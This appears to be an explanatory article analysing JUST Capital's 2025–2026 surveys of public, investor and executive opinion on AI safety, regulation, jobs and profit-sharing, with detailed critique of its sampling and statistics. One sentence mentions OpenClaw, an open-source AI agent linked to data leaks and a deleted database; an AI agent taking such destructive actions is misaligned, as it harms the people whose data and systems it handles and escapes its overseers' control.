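# JUST Capital's polling on public and investor views of AI risk

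## What JUST Capital is and how it surveys opinion on AI

JUST Capital is a New York nonprofit that asks Americans how large companies should behave and uses their answers to rank the companies. Its best-known founder is Paul Tudor Jones, a billionaire hedge fund manager who has warned about the dangers of AI, and its chief executive is Martin Whittaker. Since autumn 2025 it has surveyed the American public, professional investors, and senior people in business about AI every quarter. The questions cover how worried people are about AI, how much companies should spend on making it safe, how closely government should regulate it, and how it will affect jobs.

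### Origins and the ranking model

JUST Capital was established as a corporation in 2013. That date comes from the audited accounts for its first eighteen months, now online as JUST Capital's *Financial Statements* (2024). They show about $456,000 of spending in the second half of that year, most of it on donated legal work and recruitment, and $300,500 in interest-free loans from a board member. JUST Capital's first AI report, *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), gives the founding year as 2014, as does *Here's the one thing America agrees on* (Fry, 2015), a Fortune article about its early survey research. The later date probably comes from the start of normal operations. In the tax filings on ProPublica's *Just Capital Foundation Inc* page, 2014 is the first year with any donations and the first with Whittaker as chief executive.

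JUST Capital's *FAQ*, which dates from about 2019, lists the writer Deepak Chopra and the media executive Arianna Huffington among the founders, along with Jones. Contributions supplied about 94% of the organization's $11.8 million in revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica. JUST Capital says it accepts no money from companies in return for ranking them.

The ranking model starts with polling. Staff use focus groups and interviews to find out which issues people consider when they judge a company. A large survey then measures how much each issue matters to the public, using max-diff and similar scaling methods, and the issues that matter more get more weight in a company's score. In 2019, for example, JUST Capital and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 4,000 people to weight 29 issues. JUST Capital then scored the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of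 the largest listed US firms, on those issues. JUST Capital's *Form 990* (2024), its tax return for 2023, also puts polling before company metrics.

For the weighting surveys, JUST Capital said it used probability-based samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Its AI polling uses a different sampling method.

### From one question to a quarterly survey

AI seems to have entered JUST Capital's polling as a single item in a long questionnaire. In the 2024 edition of its annual survey, Americans' Views on Business, 70% of the public said that chief executives of large companies have a role in ensuring the ethical use of AI, according to *4 Trends We're Tracking On How America's Most JUST Companies Are Managing* (2024). A year later JUST Capital put the share at 81%. It did not name the survey it used for the newer figure, and the wording had changed slightly,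 from "ensuring" ethical use to "addressing" it, so the 11-point rise may partly reflect a different question or sample. No AI question from 2023 has been found, nor any dedicated AI survey before the autumn 2025 one, which JUST Capital called "inaugural".

Four rounds of that survey, or waves, had appeared by late 2026.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Sept 27–Nov 14, 2025 | Jan 19–27, 2026 | Apr 16–27, 2026 | July 20–27, 2026 |
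| Publication | December 2025 | April 2026, as "Spring 2026" | June 2026, as "Mid-Year 2026" | Autumn 2026 |
| Public (supplier: The Harris Poll) | 2,052 adults | 1,000 adults | 1,000 adults | 1,000 adults |
| Screen for the public | None | AI users or people with some interest in AI; 72% qualified | Same screen; 80% qualified | Not stated |
| Investors | 98, from the Robin Hood Investors Conference | 100, from NewtonX | 102, from NewtonX (101 in the methods note) | 128, from NewtonX |
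| Corporate leaders (supplier: Gerson Lehrman Group) | 111 | 103 | 105 | 104 |

JUST Capital's seasonal labels can mislead because they are later than the interviews. *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) uses interviews from January. Its next report, *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), labels answers from April "Summer 2026". Matching a change in opinion to a news event therefore requires the fieldwork dates.

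"Investors" here means people who manage or analyze money for a living, not shareholders at large. In Wave 1 they were registered attendees of a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity that Jones, JUST Capital's own founder, also helped create in 1988. This doesn't bias the answers in any obvious direction, but the 98 respondents had signed up for a charity's investment conference and chosen to fill in a questionnaire, so they are not a cross-section of the finance industry. From Wave 2 on, the investors came from NewtonX, a market research company that recruits verified professionals. In each of the first three waves, only about half the group were institutional investors or portfolio managers, and the rest were analysts or had related jobs.

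The corporate leaders were recruited through Gerson Lehrman Group, an expert network that connects paying clients with people who know an industry from inside. They were top executives, or board members and senior managers with a say in how an organization of 500 or more employees adopts AI. Such people have a stake in AI going well. The mix has also changed. Based on JUST Capital's published counts, top executives made up 82% of the group in Waves 1 and 2, 71% in Wave 3 and 63% in Wave 4. A shift in this group's answers could therefore reflect a change in who was surveyed.

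The largest change in survey design was to the public sample. Wave 1 covered all adults. In Waves 2 and 3, Harris surveyed only adults who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it, a group that can be called the AI-engaged public. In Wave 2, 34% of those who qualified still described themselves as skeptical about AI and its daily uses. For Wave 4, JUST Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public* (2026) describes 1,000 adults "aligned to population benchmarks" and mentions no screen. The screen may still have applied, because JUST Capital used the same phrase in its summaries of Waves 2 and 3.

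JUST Capital supplements its quarterly survey with several smaller efforts. Wave 1 also included focus groups with 36 Americans, all of whom had used AI, and interviews with eight executives. In August 2026, JUST Capital launched the National AI Monitor, for which Harris asks about 1,000 adults each month whether AI has affected them for better or worse. The monitor's score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, excluding "I don't know." JUST Capital has also run one-off polls, including one in August on slowing AI development, and counted what large companies disclose about AI.

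### What the margins of error cover

Harris finds its online respondents among people who have agreed to take its surveys. This is called an opt-in sample, and it is not drawn at random from the population. Pollsters correct for some of the resulting bias by weighting. If women are 51% of adults but only 45% of respondents, each woman's answer counts as 51/45, or about 1.13 answers, and each man's counts for correspondingly less. Pollsters can do the same for age, education, region and any other trait for which they have reliable population figures, but they cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. People who join online panels may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, which could skew the results of a survey about AI.

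For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is near one half. For a change between two separate samples, the two sources of error add up under the root:

margin on a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

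For a result near 50% among 100 investors or corporate leaders, the first formula gives a margin of error of plus or minus 9.8 points for a single figure, and the second gives 13.9 points for a change between waves. A change of less than about 14 points could therefore reasonably be due to chance. Results near 0% or 100% have narrower margins. Both formulas assume random samples, which these are not, so the true uncertainty is larger by an amount that no formula can give.

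Harris reports a slightly different measure for the public, a "Bayesian credible interval". A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions of the model. Because the panel consists of volunteers rather than a random sample, the calculation in effect assumes that the panel resembles the population after weighting. If it does not, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. For its one-off polls of August and September 2026, JUST Capital stated that for a non-probability sample "no estimate of theoretical sampling error can be calculated". The quarterly surveys report uncertainty differently, but their sampling is no closer to random than in those polls.

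The published interval for Wave 2 also looks too narrow. For Wave 1, with 2,052 adults, Harris gave plus or minus 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.2 that the formula gives for a random sample of that size, as expected because weighting usually reduces precision. For Wave 2, Harris gave 2.5, although the sample was less than half as large and the formula gives 3.1 for 1,000 people even before weighting. For Wave 3, also with 1,000 people, it gave 3. Harris's intervals for later surveys of almost the same size range from 3.1 points, in an August 2026 poll of people aged 18 to 25, to 3.6, in the annual survey in JUST Capital's *Americans' Views on Business 2026* (2026). A cautious reading applies the widest of these, 3.6, to the public in Waves 2 and 3. A change between Waves 1 and 2 then needs to exceed about 4.4 points to be distinguished from sampling error, and a change between Waves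 2 and 3 about 5.1.

### One trend worked through

In each of the first three waves, JUST Capital asked whether AI would be a net positive or net negative for society within the next five years. The Wave 4 release does not include a result for this question.

| Expecting a net positive | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% | 90% |

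The public's line looks like steadily growing confidence. But the 58% describes all adults, while the 66% and the 70% describe only those who passed the screen. To compare like with like, the people Harris turned away have to go back in. Suppose that x percent of them would have called AI a net positive. In Wave 2, 72% of adults qualified and 28% did not, so the share among all adults would have been

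0.72 × 66 + 0.28 × x = 47.5 + 0.28x

This equals Wave 1's 58% when x is about 37, so opinion did not change between autumn and January if about 37% of the excluded adults were hopeful about AI. Opinion improved if the share was higher and worsened if it was lower. At 25%, the figure for all adults would be about 54.5%, a fall of three or four points. Nobody asked the excluded adults this question, but they neither use AI nor take an interest in it. The share of them who are hopeful is therefore presumably lower than the 66% among those who qualified, and a figure of 37% or below is easy to believe.

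Wave 3 stands up better, because the screen let more people through:

0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × x = 56 + 0.20x

Here the rise since autumn disappears only if x is 10 or lower. If every excluded adult expected AI to do net harm, the overall figure would be 56%, two points below where it began. If x is between 25 and 37, the figure is between 61% and 63%, a gain of three to five points in half a year. Chance alone could produce a gain of about that size. The published series shows a gain of 12 points.

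The rise from 66% to 70% is also within sampling error. The increase in people who passed the screen, from 72% in January to 80% in April, may be more informative. Multiplying the two percentages for each month gives the share of adults who were both engaged with AI and hopeful about it, which rose from about 48% to 56%. The pass rate in a volunteer panel is a rough measure of how many Americans use AI or care about it, but if it is close to right, part of the rise came from more people coming into contact with AI rather than from existing users becoming more hopeful.

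In a Wave 2 footnote, JUST Capital acknowledged that its definition of the public had changed and described differences from Wave 1 as "directional shifts in sentiment, not precise statistical trends". That warning is fair, but the arithmetic suggests it is too weak, because even the direction of the Wave 2 change depends on how people who were never asked would have answered. A second footnote gives a similar warning about the investors, because JUST Capital had switched from surveying conference guests to surveying NewtonX recruits. Wave 3 repeats neither warning. JUST Capital still lists the screening rule in the methods section at the back, but the main text presents the public's figures as a single series from 58% to 70% and calls them "the most consistent positive trend in the survey".

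In the investor series, the jump from 80% to 94% coincides with the change of supplier, and no calculation can separate a real change in opinion from the effect of the switch. The drop from 94% to 76% is between two NewtonX samples recruited in the same way, and it is nearly twice the 9.5 points that the formula allows for chance at those percentages. Views probably did become less positive among the investors NewtonX can reach, though the hundred surveyed in January may have been unusually positive. Corporate leaders' views barely changed.

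The Wave 3 report also contains subtraction errors. One table lists the rise in the public's expectation that AI will help corporate profitability, from 63% to 70%, as 10 points instead of 7. Another lists the fall in investors' concern about environmental harm, from 40% to 35%, as 15 points instead of 5. The report's choice of baselines is a bigger problem. JUST Capital describes the share of the public expecting AI to improve worker productivity as "up from 47% in Spring 2026" to 56%, but the 47% is from Wave 1. The Wave 2 figure was 60%, so the public had become slightly less hopeful on this question since January. The key findings also present corporate leaders as increasingly worried about AI's effect on the environment, with 47% expecting a negative effect, up from 34%. The 34% is also from Wave 1, and the Wave 2 figure was 55%.

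## What the three groups say about AI safety, safety spending and regulation

In all four waves, investors, corporate leaders and the public worried more about AI causing harm than about the United States losing an AI race. JUST Capital asks respondents to rate their concern about several issues from 1 to 10, and counts those who answer 8 or higher as highly concerned. The issues include "safety and security", which means preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. "Social stability" covers automation that reduces hiring and wages and worsens inequality, and "competition and growth" covers the risk that the US will move too slowly to win the race.

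### Safety, social stability and competitiveness

| Highly concerned about | Investors, Wave 1 | Investors, Wave 2 | Investors, Wave 3 | Public, Wave 1 | Public, Wave 2 | Corporate leaders, Wave 1 | Corporate leaders, Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 62% | 50% | 62% | 53% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Social stability | 58% | 38% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 41% | 35% |
| Competition and growth | 32% | 18% | 20% | 35% | 27% | 26% | 32% |

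In its written findings for Wave 3, JUST Capital gives these percentages only for investors but reports that safety came first in all three groups. Environmental harm came third for the public at 41%, so at least 41% must have been highly concerned about each of the top two issues, safety and social stability. In its written findings for Wave 4, JUST Capital again reports that safety ranked above competitiveness in every group, but gives no percentages.

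In the table, safety leads competitiveness by 18 to 42 points, far too much to be due to chance. Its lead over social stability is sometimes small, as among investors in Wave 1, where it was about four people out of 98.

Someone who cares a great deal about American leadership in AI but thinks the country is comfortably ahead has little reason to worry that it is moving too slowly, so a low score for competitiveness doesn't mean that people are indifferent to it. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked separately how important it is for the US to lead in AI and whether the US or China is more advanced. Most Americans see leadership as crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Gallup found that they favor American progress in AI while giving priority to rules for safety and data security. JUST Capital's numbers are compatible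 with both findings.

Investors' concern about safety fell from 62% to 50% and then returned to 62%. Both changes are within the roughly 14 points that chance allows in samples this small. Concern about social stability fell 20 points and then rose 17, and both changes exceed that margin. The fall coincided with the change of supplier but the rise did not, so either investors changed their minds or the January group was unusually unconcerned. An unusual January sample would explain both the fall and the recovery, and the autumn and April answers are nearly identical.

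JUST Capital attributes January's calm to the strong market performance of AI-linked companies and early productivity gains. For the rebound, it points to Mythos, an April model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent linked to data leaks and a deleted database. It also cites the Citrini memo, a widely read speculative piece for investors about AI's risks to the economy.

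The timing is consistent with the market explanation. In BCG's *Investors Believe in AI* (2026), an index of large companies' shares worldwide peaked in January and was about 6% lower on March 23. But a conflict had broken out in the Middle East by then, so the decline may have had little to do with AI. The incidents explain the changes less well. Mythos and OpenClaw relate to safety, and the change in concern about safety is the one that could be chance. The change in concern about "social stability" was larger, but only the memo deals with the kind of economic disruption that term describes. JUST Capital inferred both explanations from timing, and investors did not give them as reasons.

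The Wave 2 screen again makes the public's results harder to compare between waves. The six-point drop in concern about safety would disappear if 68% of the adults Harris turned away were highly concerned, which is possible for people who avoid AI. The eight-point drop in concern about competitiveness would disappear if 56% of them were highly concerned that the US is losing the AI race. That is hard to believe of people with no interest in the technology, so some of that drop is probably real.

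### Which risks people rank highest

JUST Capital also asks respondents to rank specific safety risks, and it reports the share who put each one first or second. In Wave 1, respondents ranked five risks. Disinformation was in the top two for 66% of investors and 65% of corporate leaders, and malicious use was for 64% of investors and 49% of corporate leaders. Fewer chose loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system (12% of investors and 21% of corporate leaders), or environmental impact (12% and 15%).

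The public's answers were more evenly spread. Four of the five risks averaged about 43% each, and JUST Capital concluded that the public "worries about them all". The ranking can't show that, because each person picked a top two, so each group's percentages add up to 200% however worried its members are. Random answers would give each risk about 40%. The public's fifth risk got only about 28%, so the answers were not random, but an even spread can come from uncertainty about the risks as easily as from equal worry about all of them.

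In Wave 2, JUST Capital lengthened the list to seven. It kept disinformation (now "misinformation and manipulation"), malicious use and loss of control, and added inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, erosion of human oversight and poor data governance. The average share must then fall, even if nobody's opinion changes:

five risks: 2/5 = 40%

seven risks: 2/7 ≈ 29%

Misinformation and malicious use still led in all three groups. JUST Capital wrote that loss of control "fell notably" in the ranking, perhaps because of "greater realism" about near-term risks compared with abstract existential ones. But if every share shrank in proportion to the longer list, the 21% of corporate leaders who chose loss of control in Wave 1 would become 15% even if nobody had become more realistic. Loss of control could also fall in the ranking because some of the new risks placed above it. One of the new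 risks, erosion of human oversight, is similar to loss of control, so people worried about humans losing control of AI now had two answers that fit.

The share of investors choosing loss of control did not fall. It was 12% in Wave 1, and no risk in any group was below 12% in Wave 2. In Wave 3, JUST Capital reported that concern about loss of control had risen since the previous wave, though it still ranked low. A fairer test would compare how often people ranked loss of control above misinformation and malicious use in each wave, since all three were on both lists. JUST Capital has the rankings to do this but has not published the comparison. Its remark in Wave 3 that the leading risks had "moderated from Fall 2025 peaks" has the same problem.

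### How much companies should spend on safety

The safety share is the percentage of a company's AI spending that respondents think should go to making AI safe. JUST Capital groups the answers into bands and uses 5% as the dividing line in its reports.

| Safety share | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wanting more than 5% | A majority | 59% | 59% |
| Investors wanting more than 5% | 57% | 49% | 56% |
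| Corporate leaders saying up to 5% | The more common answer | 66% | 54% |

For Wave 4, JUST Capital reported only that expectations "diverge". The public and corporate leaders have differed in every wave. Investors' position is less clear. After Wave 2, JUST Capital grouped them with corporate leaders as "more measured" and called their drop from 57% to 49% "a modest but real recalibration". After Wave 3, it said they largely agreed with the public. Changes of seven or eight points among 100 people are well within sampling error, and the first also coincided with the change of supplier. The safest reading is that investors have been split roughly in half throughout, leaning slightly toward more than 5%.

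From Wave 2 on, JUST Capital told respondents to exclude infrastructure from total AI spending. If a company spends $100 million on AI, including $70 million on data centers and chips, a 5% safety share is $5 million with infrastructure and $1.5 million without it. Respondents with a dollar amount in mind should therefore have chosen a higher percentage after the change. Investors' percentages did not rise, and the public's majority remained. Many respondents may be choosing a percentage that sounds reasonable rather than working from a dollar amount.

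The groups may also mean different things by "safety". In the Wave 1 interviews, the head of technology at a medical device maker told JUST Capital that business leaders were increasingly willing to invest in safety, and gave the example of securing the company's own design documents when it uses them to train AI. That is information security, which many companies would pay for anyway.

Announcing the first results in October 2025, JUST Capital (2025) said that 5% of AI spending "represents a dollar amount in the hundreds of billions". This looks too high by about a factor of ten. Total spending would have to be $2 trillion for 5% to equal even $100 billion. The news site Quartz, reporting on the same survey, put major technology firms' total commitments to data centers, chips and infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Five percent of $200 billion to $1 trillion is $10 billion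 to $50 billion. The annual amount under JUST Capital's newer definition would be smaller, because commitments can run over several years and most of this money is for the infrastructure that JUST Capital later excluded.

In the same announcement, JUST Capital noted that the leading AI developers and users had not disclosed what they spend on safety. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far a 5% share would be from what these companies spend now.

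### Regulation and responsibility

In Wave 1, JUST Capital asked whether government should adopt various AI policies "even if they may slow business innovation or increase cost". A majority of the public backed each policy. The report puts support at 58% to 76% in one place and 55% to 76% in another. Among investors and corporate leaders, at least 79% supported policies against misinformation and 72% supported content protections or watermarking, but they were less keen on taxing AI or on extended financial support for displaced workers.

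Answers to a new question in Wave 2 seemed to reverse this pattern. JUST Capital asked how much oversight AI should face compared with social media, and 79% of investors and 78% of corporate leaders said more, against 59% of the AI-engaged public. JUST Capital found this "somewhat counterintuitive" and suggested that business prefers clear rules and a level playing field. Both results can be true because social media developed in the US with little regulation, so an investor can want more oversight for AI than for social media while supporting only rules on fake content. The public sample also left out the least engaged adults, whose views on oversight might differ.

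Watermarking, or marking content as AI-generated, has strong support in all three groups. In JUST Capital's spring results, 81% of the public and 93% of investors said companies should use a watermark. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, already requires some of this marking. In response, Anthropic announced invisible watermarks in Claude's text everywhere it offers the model. Support for outside testing extends beyond JUST Capital's samples. A vast majority of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

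In Wave 1, the public and corporate leaders said companies and governments share responsibility for using AI safely. By Wave 4, the public held the companies that build AI and the companies that deploy it almost equally responsible. Some deployers agree. An engineer at a manufacturer told JUST Capital in Wave 1 that a failure would damage the company's reputation even if its suppliers had agreed to cover the losses, and that many companies were adopting AI slowly for this reason.

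### The August 2026 poll on slowing AI

On August 18, 2026, JUST Capital asked 1,000 adults whether they favored pausing or slowing AI development so that every new model could be checked more closely. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% said yes, half of them strongly. Support was 78% among people who use AI every day and lower among those who use it less often than weekly, mainly because more of them were unsure, not because more were opposed.

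The question mentioned a benefit, more careful evaluation, but no drawbacks. It also combined slowing development with stopping it, though a person can want the first without the second. JUST Capital asked about drawbacks separately, so respondents didn't have to weigh them against the benefit. Among all adults, 40% said that losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused, 35% said the same of the difficulty of getting companies abroad to cooperate, and 33% said so of competition from Chinese models. Job losses at AI companies and infrastructure builders worried 30%, and a broader downturn worried 26%.

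Daily users were more likely than adults overall to call each of the five a major problem (40% compared with 26% for a downturn). They were also more likely to say a pause would increase their trust in AI models (72% compared with 55%). Perhaps people who know AI well see both the need for caution and its drawbacks. Or some respondents may tend to pick the strongest option whatever the question, and "every day" is the top option on the question about use. Total support was the same 78% among people who use AI a few times a week, but 29% were strongly in favor and 49% somewhat, while for daily users it was the other way round. The two groups differ only in how strongly they agreed, which is what a habit of picking the strongest option would produce. Asking half the sample whether AI should develop faster would help to separate the explanations.

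Catastrophe also isn't the main concern for most supporters of a pause. When asked what they most wanted a pause to address, 20% of supporters (about 14% of all adults) named AI safety, including loss of control and AI causing harm. Another 21% named data privacy and security, 16% named accuracy, and 23% gave no specific concern.

Respondents also disagreed on who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, followed by a coalition of AI companies with 18% and an international board of experts with 13%, while 20% were unsure. JUST Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, the press release for the poll, wrongly attributes the 23% to daily users. Daily users leaned toward industry, with 47% choosing either the company coalition or an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, compared with 29% of adults overall. Unlike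 the agreement scales, this question has no strongest option, so the difference is harder to explain by a tendency to pick the strongest answer.

### How other polls compare

Other pollsters have found similar majorities. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently. In the polls with results by party, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. JUST Capital's 72% falls toward the top of the range, as one might expect from a question that offers a benefit.

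An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked about the pace of AI, not a policy. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. In the September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. JUST Capital had combined those two ideas, so some of its 72% would probably reject an outright pause.

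Support weakens when the question mentions falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. The type of drawback seems to matter, because most of the public in JUST Capital's Wave 1 accepted regulation that might slow business innovation.

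An agreement between rivals would, in principle, remove the fear of falling behind. On September 14 and 15, JUST Capital surveyed 2,000 adults from opt-in panels about AI safety and China. It reported alongside its Wave 4 results that the public wants the two countries to work together on AI safety, but gave no percentage. According to Hendrix, President Trump was arguing at the time that "whoever wins AI, wins". Gallup also found majority support for developing AI in cooperation with other countries, but its questions included working with allies, which is easier to endorse than working with China.

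## What they say about jobs, displaced workers and who gains

The public and corporate leaders were much further apart on jobs than on safety. In Wave 1, 48% of the public predicted that AI would replace workers and eliminate many jobs, according to an op-ed by Whittaker that accompanies JUST Capital's *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026). CNBC's *AI's potential excites executives and investors but general public remains skeptical* (2025) reported that only 20% of corporate leaders agreed. Most leaders (64%) expected AI to make people more productive in their current jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

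### Mass layoffs or fewer entry-level jobs

In Wave 2, JUST Capital added a more specific question about the most likely outcome for the workforce over the next two to three years. Respondents could choose large-scale job losses across many industries, fewer entry-level positions with higher skill requirements for the remaining jobs, significant job creation, little overall change, or "not sure".

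| Most likely outcome | Public, Wave 2 | Public, Wave 3 | Corporate leaders, Wave 2 | Corporate leaders, Wave 3 | Investors, Wave 2 | Investors, Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale job losses | 30% | 30% | 13% | 22% | 10% | 20% |
| Fewer entry-level positions | 30% | 29% | 55% | 52% | 68% | 60% |

The new question gave pessimists a second answer, and the Wave 2 sample left out adults with no interest in AI, so the drop from 48% to 30% among the public doesn't mean people became less worried.

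Investors and corporate leaders were less likely than the public to think AI would raise unemployment through mass layoffs, and JUST Capital wrote that these "more informed audiences" had reframed displacement as a change in skills. But in the same wave of polling, 75% of investors and 72% of corporate leaders expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment, compared with 57% of the public. These findings are compatible, because companies that stop hiring beginners can raise unemployment without dismissing anyone.

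JUST Capital highlighted in its Wave 3 report that the share of corporate leaders expecting large-scale losses had "jumped 70%". In its press release, *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree on How AI-Driven Gains* (2026), it said the share had "nearly doubled". The change was from 13% to 22%, or from about 13 people out of 103 to 23 out of 105. The margin of error on that change is

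1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/103 + 0.22 × 0.78/105) ≈ 10.2 points

so a rise of nine points could be due to chance. The Wave 3 group also had fewer top executives in it. Among investors, the rise of ten points is almost exactly at the margin for that group, 9.7 points.

The two changes are harder to dismiss together than separately. Worry about mass layoffs rose in two separate samples by an average of 9.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Business people probably became more worried between January and April, but even if the samples were random, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points.

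JUST Capital gave no Wave 4 percentages for predictions of large-scale job losses. In a release now reproduced in its *36% of Recent Grads Would Use AI-Freed Time to Build Something*, it wrote that such predictions had declined "over the past year". That is hard to reconcile with Wave 3, in which the share predicting these losses had risen in two groups and stayed level in the third. Either the share fell sharply by July, or JUST Capital was comparing results from the new question with the 48% from the old one. In a later newsletter, Whittaker wrote that 52% of corporate leaders and 58% of investors expected fewer entry-level roles. He did not name the wave, but it was probably Wave 4, and both figures are close to those from April.

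Larger surveys of businesses give more support to the entry-level answer than to mass layoffs. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), based mainly on 603 responses from financial executives in late 2025, found little evidence that companies had cut jobs because of AI or expected to soon. Larger firms in particular did expect a shift from routine clerical work to skilled technical work. The New York Fed's research blog post *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about firms in its region, even though more than 60% of service firms there now use AI, up from 40% a year earlier.

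The public's hopes for people who keep their jobs have stalled since January. Optimism about productivity fell four points, although JUST Capital presented it as rising by comparing it with Wave 1. It made the same mistake with job satisfaction, which it described as up 14 points "since Spring 2026" to 50%. The rise since Wave 2 was one point, from 49%.

### Support for displaced workers

JUST Capital asks the public and investors which forms of worker support are critical for companies adopting AI, and asks corporate leaders which ones their companies provide.

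| Action | Public: critical | Investors: critical | Corporate leaders: doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and skill development | 57% (Wave 2) | 72% | 68% |
| Advance notice of layoffs | 64% | 57% | 27% |
| Career counseling and other help after layoffs | 57% (Wave 2) | 45% (Wave 2) | 31% |
| Paying into an industry-wide fund | 51% (Wave 2) | 31% (Wave 2) | 13% |

Figures are from Wave 3 unless marked. Another 23% of corporate leaders in Wave 3 said their companies did none of these things.

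Training is the exception to the general gap, but its figures are the least stable. In Wave 1, 90% of the public and 97% of investors called it critical. In Wave 2, the shares were 57% and 70%. Opinion on something so uncontroversial is unlikely to change that much in three months, so JUST Capital probably changed the answer scale or how it counted answers.

In its June newsletter, *23% of Execs Have No Plans for Displaced Workers* (2026), JUST Capital wrote that "one possible explanation" for the rest of the gap is that most companies are not yet laying off enough people to need such programs. It noted that only 19% of corporate leaders reported significant job cuts so far. This explanation works well for advance notice, since a company with no layoffs has nothing to announce. More leaders reported giving notice (27%) than significant cuts. The explanation works less well for an industry-wide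 fund, which companies would need to build up before layoffs began.

The evidence on layoffs is also inconsistent. JUST Capital wrote in its Wave 2 report that 9% of leaders were seeing significant job cuts, but the chart in the same report shows 18%, with another 24% planning cuts. The share in Wave 3, in April, was 19%, so it had either doubled or barely changed, depending on which Wave 2 figure is right. A direct test would compare support at companies that have and haven't made cuts, but 19% of the Wave 3 sample is only about 20 people. JUST Capital would have to combine several waves to learn much from them.

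In Wave 3, 58% of the public, 43% of investors and 17% of corporate leaders wanted companies to put more than 5% of their AI spending, excluding infrastructure, toward retraining, severance and other help for displaced workers. Almost the same share of the public, 59%, wanted more than 5% to go to safety. It seems more likely that many people find "more than 5%" a reasonable amount for any good cause than that they considered the two needs separately and reached the same figure.

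JUST Capital described the leaders' 17% as a sign of growing commitment. Its report gave the Wave 1 figure as 9% in one place and 8% in another, and so described the increase as both "almost doubled" and "more than doubling". The number of leaders rose from about 10 out of 111 to 18 out of 105, an increase of borderline statistical significance.

### Who should get the profits

In Wave 3, 72% of the public said AI benefits shareholders, and 32% said it benefits workers. JUST Capital also asked all three groups how companies should distribute profits from AI, and each respondent named three top priorities.

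| Among top three priorities, Wave 3 | Public | Investors | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting in the workforce | 63% | 67% | Not in the text |
| Lower prices for customers | 57% | 46% | 40% |
| Innovation and R&D | Not in the text | 48% | 72% |
| Returns to shareholders | Not in the text | 46% | 54% |

Corporate leaders' priorities have been fairly steady. In Wave 1, when respondents divided the profits by percentage, leaders gave 30% to R&D and 28% to shareholders. They gave 15% to worker training according to the full report, but 17% according to the press release, *Research Reveals Key Insights on Responsible Corporate AI Deployment*.

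Investors appear to have shifted from favoring shareholders to favoring workers. When JUST Capital announced its first results in October 2025, it wrote that investors believed "the majority of gains should be allocated to shareholders". By April 2026, more investors named the workforce as a priority than named shareholders.

Some of this comes from the change in format. An investor asked for percentages might give 55% of the gains to shareholders, 20% to R&D, 15% to workers and 10% to customers. Shareholders would then get almost four times as much as workers, but if the same investor were asked for three priorities, shareholders and workers would each get one vote. The later format doesn't show how strongly people prefer their first choice.

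However, the format alone can't easily explain why shareholders fell behind. In Wave 3, 54% of investors left shareholders out of their top three. They could give shareholders at most 25% of the gains, because the fourth-largest share can't be bigger than a quarter. Even if they all gave that much, the other 46% would have to give shareholders an average of about 79% for the overall average to reach half. If the first group gave 10%, the second would have to give an average of 97%. Few investors are likely to hold views that extreme.

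The source of the investors also changed. Those in Wave 1 were conference guests, while NewtonX recruited the later ones. The workers' option became more attractive too, since by Wave 2 it included higher wages and better benefits as well as training. Opinion may also have shifted. Waves 2 and 3 used the same format and supplier, but investors ranked the workforce slightly below R&D and shareholders in Wave 2 and about 20 points above both three months later. With only about a hundred people in each sample, this is weak evidence of a real shift, and it shows little about how investors would divide an actual sum of money.

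These options all let companies decide how to distribute the gains. In a 2026 newsletter, JUST Capital reported polling people on ways to share AI's gains more widely. Nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents preferred public ownership stakes and similar arrangements.

### Environmental harm and data centers

About a third of the public expected AI to harm the environment in each of the first three waves. Investors were more pessimistic (56%, 49% and 57%), as were corporate leaders from Wave 2 onward. In Wave 1, 42% of corporate leaders said environmental impact was not part of their AI strategy.

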